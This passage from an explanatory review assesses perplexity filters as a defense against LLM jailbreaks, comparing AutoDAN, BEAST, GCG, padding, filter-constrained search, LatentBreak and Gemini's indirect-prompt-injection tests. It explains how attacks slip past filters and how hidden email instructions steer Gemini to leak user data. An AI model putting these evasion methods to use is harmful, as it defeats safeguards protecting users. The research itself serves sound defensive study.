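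Moving the threshold wouldn't have stopped AutoDAN. The median user prompt had a perplexity of 126, ten times the average for AutoDAN suffixes on Vicuna. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success below 60%. A defender could also flag unusually low perplexity, but an attacker could then allow slightly less predictable words.

AutoDAN's suffixes also worked on models that the search had never used. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which filters harmful prompts and replies. They also put a perplexity filter in front of the service. AutoDAN succeeded despite these filters in 58.9% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 28.9% on GPT-4, compared with 7.5% and 0% for penalized GCG. *AdvPrompter* (2024), from another group, found that GCG had high success but very high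 perplexity, while AutoDAN's prompts had low perplexity.

### How BEAST gets fluency from sampling

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduced a simpler method called BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack). It samples likely next tokens from the model under attack, as in ordinary text generation, and uses beam search to select among them. It uses no gradients or perplexity penalty.

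BEAST uses beam search, which keeps several partial strings at once. With ten partial suffixes, it might sample ten next tokens for each, giving 100 longer candidates. It scores each candidate by how likely the model is to produce the agreeing opening after it, keeps the best ten and repeats. A weak start can therefore drop out later, whereas AutoDAN commits to each token before moving on. The suffix is fairly fluent because every token in it came from the model's own predictions.

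But the sampling doesn't guarantee fluency, because BEAST draws the tokens for each partial suffix without replacement. After "by inject", one draw will almost certainly be "ing", and all the others have to be poor fits. If one of these makes the agreeing opening more likely, the search may keep it. AutoDAN's score would penalize such a token for its low probability, but BEAST's score ignores it. This may be why Sadasivan and colleagues found that sampling more tokens raised the success rate but made the suffixes less readable.

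They tested BEAST on the first 100 AdvBench requests, with a limit of one or two minutes per request on a single graphics processor. Their filter was the basic one, with the same AdvBench threshold rule that Jain and colleagues had used. On Vicuna-7B, which complied with 7% of the bare requests, the success rates were:

| Method | One minute, no filter | One minute, with filter | Two minutes, no filter | Two minutes, with filter |
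|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89% | 70% | 96% | 70% |
| AutoDAN | 20% | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues' genetic method | 10% | 6% | 24% | 18% |

In the one-minute test, the filter stopped about a fifth of BEAST's otherwise successful attacks, but 70% of all attacks still succeeded. A second minute of search raised the success rate by seven percentage points without the filter and did not change it with the filter. This would be expected if the extra search found more effective suffixes partly by accepting less likely tokens. BEAST's only means of avoiding the filter was to sample likely tokens, so Sadasivan and colleagues could presumably have done better by also discarding candidates above the perplexity threshold during the search.

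BEAST's suffixes were 40 tokens long, so this filter could easily miss a few strange tokens in a row. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how BEAST would do against a windowed filter, which was the hardest for penalized GCG to evade.

The scoring was generous too. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained no listed refusal phrase. If every reply to every prompt had the same chance of success, a 36% chance per reply would give 89% over five replies, and 21% would give about 70%. In practice, some prompts work nearly every time and others never do, so the average per reply was probably higher. The five-reply rule can't explain the whole result, because bare requests to Vicuna succeeded only 7% of the time under the same rule. In a separate check without the filter, human raters judged that 96% of 50 attacks had worked, close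 to the 98% from phrase matching.

Under the rule, Guanaco complied with 93% of the bare requests and Pythia-7B with 99%, so BEAST's scores of 100% and 99% on these models are weak evidence of the attack's strength. Its results are more useful on Vicuna-13B, where it raised success from 1% to 82% in one minute, and on Mistral-7B, where it raised success from 43% to 83%. Both results are without a filter.

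The table does not fairly rank the methods for an attacker who can run them for longer. AutoDAN takes several seconds per step, so it can write only a few tokens in one minute. Sadasivan and colleagues report that it takes more than an hour per request on their hardware. The results under the time limit do show how quickly an attack can work. With a narrower beam, BEAST reached 66% in ten seconds without the filter, whereas Jain and colleagues had hoped that the computation needed to search over text would itself protect language models.

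### Poor results on Llama 2

Neither method did well against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant of these small models. BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two, with no filter and with success in any one of five replies being enough. AutoDAN succeeded on 0% and 4% within the same limits. Sadasivan and colleagues call BEAST's low success rate on this model a limitation of their attack.

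Zhu and colleagues gave AutoDAN more time and had GPT-4 judge the replies. They optimized each suffix on one request and tested it on 25 others. With two lower weights on the attack objective, AutoDAN succeeded on 10% and 11% of the unseen requests, with average suffix perplexities of around 200. At the highest weight, it succeeded on 35%, but the average perplexity rose to 769. That is just below the threshold of 884, and the suffixes varied so much that some were probably above it. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 12% with extremely improbable suffixes. Penalized GCG had no successes, and its suffixes had an average perplexity of about 16,700.

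On Llama 2, success and fluency conflicted for AutoDAN as they did for penalized GCG, but less severely. Better safety training may leave fewer fluent suffixes that work, or AutoDAN may have missed ones that exist. Zhu and colleagues allow for the second possibility, writing that the discovery of readable prompts that work across requests on Llama 2 would reveal a limitation of AutoDAN.

Liu and colleagues' genetic method succeeded on 60.8% of requests to Llama 2. Its prompts had an average perplexity of 54, measured with GPT-2, and the filter stopped none of these attacks. When they reused each prompt on the next 20 requests, it still worked 28% of the time. They ran these tests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and the method did poorly when a strong one was present.

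## What later tests show about perplexity filters

AutoDAN and BEAST get past a perplexity filter by generating text to which the model assigns high probability. Later studies tested whether an attacker needs fluent text, and whether a stricter or better-designed filter can resist attacks.

### Padding the prompt

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ran the simplest test in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. To avoid disputes about what counts as a bad reply, they defined a reply as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to avoid the word, then asked them questions likely to elicit it.

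A perplexity filter perfectly separated prompts with ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts, so the attack failed every time. Kim and colleagues then kept the suffixes and padded the prompts with ordinary, very predictable text. Almost all the padded prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt. With padding, the attack succeeded against the filter on 100% of questions for an instruction-tuned Llama, 93% for Vicuna and 76% for Llama 2.

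Padding works because the filter averages over the whole prompt. In the earlier example, 30 ordinary tokens at 3 nats and 10 strange ones at 9 nats average 4.5 nats. Adding 300 tokens at 0.5 nats lowers the average to about 1 nat, a perplexity below 3, whereas the 30 ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of about 20. But the last ten tokens still average 9 nats, so a windowed filter should flag the padded prompt as readily as the original.

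Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack. That goes too far, because a filter could also flag unusually low perplexity. Still, the result against the basic filter is decisive. Penalized GCG had already passed that filter nearly every time at α = 0.1, but the penalty made the attack succeed much less often. Padding passes the filter as reliably, with little or no loss of attack success on two of the three models.

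### A limit instead of a penalty

An attacker has to keep the perplexity of every window of the prompt below the threshold to pass a windowed filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues build this constraint into the search in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, allows any single message that passes a fluency check.

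The check uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here $C$ counts how often a token or pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Adding one to each pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. The filter slides an 8-token window along the prompt and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. The threshold is so high partly because a single preceding token is a poor predictor of the next, and partly because Boreiko and colleagues set it to let 99.9% of ordinary windows through. About 99.9% of prompts in a separate set of instructions also passed.

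A bigram model takes little compute to run, and it gives a text the same score whichever chat model is under attack. Anyone can also look up which pair of tokens raised the score. The model is less reliable on text unlike its mostly English training data. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean ones. The filter would probably also reject some harmless messages in German or Finnish.

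For the attacker, the important change is that the threshold becomes a limit. Penalized GCG minimizes a weighted sum of target loss and perplexity loss. Boreiko and colleagues' version of GCG minimizes the target loss alone and considers only token swaps that pass the filter. Suppose the filter's limit is 6 nats in any window and the search has found three suffixes:

| Suffix | Target loss | Worst window | Passes filter | Weighted sum, α = 0.1 | Weighted sum, α = 0.4 |
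|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.5 nats | Yes | 1.45 | 2.80 |
| B | 1.4 | 3.0 nats | Yes | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| C | 0.5 | 6.5 nats | No | 1.10 | 2.90 |

The attacker wants A because it has the lower target loss of the two candidates that pass the filter. A search with a perplexity limit picks A. At low weights, a search with a perplexity penalty picks C, which the filter blocks. At high weights, it picks B, which is more fluent than it needs to be and less effective than A. No value of the weight α makes it pick A in this example.

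Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the limit and ran them on ten open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier judged the replies, and every model had a safety-focused system prompt. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | No filter | With filter, not adapted | With filter, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
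| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues' genetic method | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for unadapted GCG with the filter, but its ten per-model rates average 1%.)

Random search tries token changes at random and keeps those that help. PAIR has a second language model reword the request. The filter almost completely stopped GCG and random search, but both recovered most of their success once they were adapted to it. Adapted GCG also did better on average than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text.

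GCG's lead over the genetic method is small, though, and it was ahead on only six of the ten models. The comparison also leaves out Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, the strongest fluent alternative to penalized GCG in earlier tests. Part of random search's 82% comes from a ready-made template placed around the request, so its lead over GCG reflects the template as well as the search.

The adapted suffixes were not readable. For random search on Llama 2, the median bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's limit of 38,276.

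### What this means for the 2023 result

Boreiko and colleagues say that the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' test created "a false sense of security". (Jonas Geiping co-wrote both papers.) Their main comparison doesn't prove that claim, because its bigram filter passes 99.9% of ordinary text and is much more lenient than Jain and colleagues' 2023 filter, whose windowed version wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts.

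In a smaller experiment, Boreiko and colleagues ran random search against Llama-2-7B protected by a windowed filter that, like Jain and colleagues' filter, used the model's own probabilities. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without the filter and 62% with it. The attack needed about seven times as much computation with the filter, which is not much of an obstacle when one successful attack can be reused.

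The threshold in this experiment was still lenient, passing 99.9% of ordinary prompts. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their bigram filter to pass only 95% of ordinary text, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on the same model. Jain and colleagues' filter was strict, which probably explains some of its apparent strength. Their penalized search was also weak, and the 2023 figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

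Searches have since improved in ways unrelated to filters. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier methods for fixing the suffix length and target reply in advance, and introduces an attack that adjusts both as it runs. The attack succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests against each of 40 open models, with suffixes averaging about seven tokens. On four widely used models, the strongest earlier gradient-based attacks had an average success rate of 53%.

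The 100% figure is for models without a perplexity filter, and the scoring is generous because Xiu and colleagues judge success by much the same qualities that their attack uses to choose its target replies. Still, the short suffixes are consistent with the 2023 test, in which penalized GCG did better with 10 tokens than with 20.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Much of the evidence so far comes from small open models, but Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on Gemini, against a different threat. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in an email or calendar entry. The instructions tell Gemini to send the user's private data to the attacker when it reads the email or entry for the user. The filter scores only the retrieved text, which makes attacks easier to detect because the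 user's own words can't dilute them.

The tests used three attacks. Beam Search, which is a different attack from BEAST, adds a string of random-looking tokens. Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and refine readable instructions. For Gemini 1.5, the table gives the share of attack texts that the filter detected when it was set to flag at most 1% of harmless emails. For Gemini 2.0, it gives the success rate of each attack's best text.

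| Attack | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success on Gemini 2.0, no filter | Success with filter, not adapted | Success with filter, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 75% | 69% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught most of the unreadable texts and none of the readable ones. It caught even more, 90%, of the unreadable texts that Shi and colleagues optimized on the open model Gemma 2 and then sent to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

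On Gemini 2.0, however, the best unreadable text worked almost as well with the filter as without it. The two results may be compatible, because an attacker who has several texts needs only one that passes. If the filter catches each text independently with a 75% chance, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 94%. A high detection rate therefore protects much less when the attacker can choose among attempts. Shi and colleagues also warn that defenses often performed differently on the two versions of Gemini.

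In the last column, two of the three adapted attacks unexpectedly did worse than the unadapted ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a poor signal. An attacker can always use the unadapted attack instead, so a defender should plan for the higher of the two rates.

Shi and colleagues also expect false alarms to be a problem. Code, mathematics and web addresses naturally have high perplexity, so a filter with a threshold that works for email may wrongly flag them. The 1% false-alarm rate was measured on emails, so it is weak evidence of how often the filter would flag a harmless program that a user pastes in.

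### What windowing adds

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, compared three filters, each set to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. One averages over the whole prompt. The other two slide a 10-token window along it and use the highest score. Of these, one takes its probabilities from the model under attack and the other from a separate model, a version of Llama 3 with extra safety training. Their "AutoDAN" is Liu and colleagues' genetic method. On Vicuna-13B, the success rates were:

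| Attack | No filter | Whole prompt | Window, scored by Vicuna | Window, scored by separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 34% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| GCG | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search with template | 85% | 85% | 66% | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues' genetic method | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| LatentBreak | 75% | 64% | 73% | 67% |

Random search and the genetic method both use long templates, which act as padding against the whole-prompt filter. Windowing removes that protection in principle, but on Vicuna it made no difference to the genetic method until a separate model did the scoring. The choice of scoring model mattered as much as the window. For GCG on Qwen-7B, 18% of attacks succeeded against a windowed filter scored by Qwen, and none succeeded when the separate model did the scoring. Jain and colleagues used the protected model's own probabilities, which are convenient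 but evidently not always the best choice.

The filter with the separate model stopped GCG on all 13 models that Mura and colleagues tested, and it flagged far fewer harmless prompts than the 2023 filter had. This is an improvement in detecting unadapted GCG, but Mura and colleagues ran the existing attacks unchanged. When the separate model scored the windows, the success rate of unadapted random search on Llama-2-7B fell from 58% to 0%. Boreiko and colleagues adapted random search to a similar filter, and it succeeded 62% of the time on the same model. The two studies used different requests and thresholds, but such a large gap suggests that adapting the attack matters more than the details of the filter.

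LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues' own attack, replaces words in the request with near-synonyms instead of adding a suffix or template. It chooses replacements that make the model's internal representation of the prompt resemble that of harmless prompts. Although its objective has no perplexity term, two-thirds of the attacks on Vicuna succeeded with the strongest filter in place. About half of that success rate is due to Vicuna answering the unmodified requests. On Llama-2-7B, which refused all the unmodified requests, LatentBreak succeeded only 11% of the time without the filter and 8% with it, so the model's own refusals stopped far more of these attacks than the filter did.

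### The 2026 audit

By August 2026, public collections held many jailbreaks written in ordinary language. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the audit in which a perplexity detector flagged nothing, used 100 prompts, mostly from such collections, that rely on role-play, invented scenarios and similar framing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, at five detector thresholds, for a total of 3,000 records. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them.

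The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, repeated for every model and checked at five thresholds, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. The result is therefore closer to zero detections in 100 prompts than to zero in 3,000. It still agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's result on human-written jailbreaks.

The average success rate was 11.5% with the detector and 13.3% without a defense. The detector never flagged anything, so it can't have caused the drop, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. Nearly all the successes came from two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. The other four had refused every prompt when no defense was in place.

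Pratap and colleagues call the outcome "a deployment failure rather than a design failure", meaning that the detector was built to catch strange text and the attacks, made without knowledge of the defense, contained none. That is fair to the designers, who had said the detector would miss human-written attacks. It is less reassuring for anyone relying on the detector, because attackers choose which kind of attack to send.

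The audit ran on a workstation without real users' traffic, so it can't show how often a deployed filter meets gibberish attacks or blocks ordinary messages. Companies do promote such filters for real products. Boreiko and colleagues cite NVIDIA documentation that, as of January 2025, recommended perplexity checks for production use.

### Checking the output instead

A defender can also inspect the model's output, and then it doesn't matter whether the prompt was gibberish, padded or fluent. In the Purple Problem, a program that searches each reply for the forbidden word solves the task completely, although every defense applied to the prompt or the model's training failed.

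Harmful content is harder to recognize than a single word. Kim and colleagues tested output filtering on a toxicity benchmark, where it cut the toxicity rates of five models to zero from a range of 32% to 92%, with no loss on a separate question-answering test. But the perfect result was guaranteed, because the filter was the same classifier that the benchmark uses for scoring. When they used HarmBench's classifier as the filter instead, it rejected 64% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. An output filter's usefulness therefore depends on how well it defines harm. Filtering can also delay replies, since the system may have to finish and check an answer before showing any of it.

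Shi and colleagues tested the perplexity filter and a defense in which a separate model judges whether Gemini's proposed action makes sense for the user's request, without seeing the retrieved email or calendar entry. Adapted attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 0% to 3% of the time against this defense and 62% to 75% of the time against the perplexity filter.

The check suits that task unusually well because sending someone a passport number is plainly not part of summarizing a meeting invitation. Shi and colleagues expect it to miss attacks whose goal resembles the user's own, such as forwarding work emails to the wrong address. They did not measure how often it blocks legitimate actions. Jailbreaks are harder for this check because the user is the attacker and a harmful answer matches the request, so the checking model would have to recognize the harm itself.
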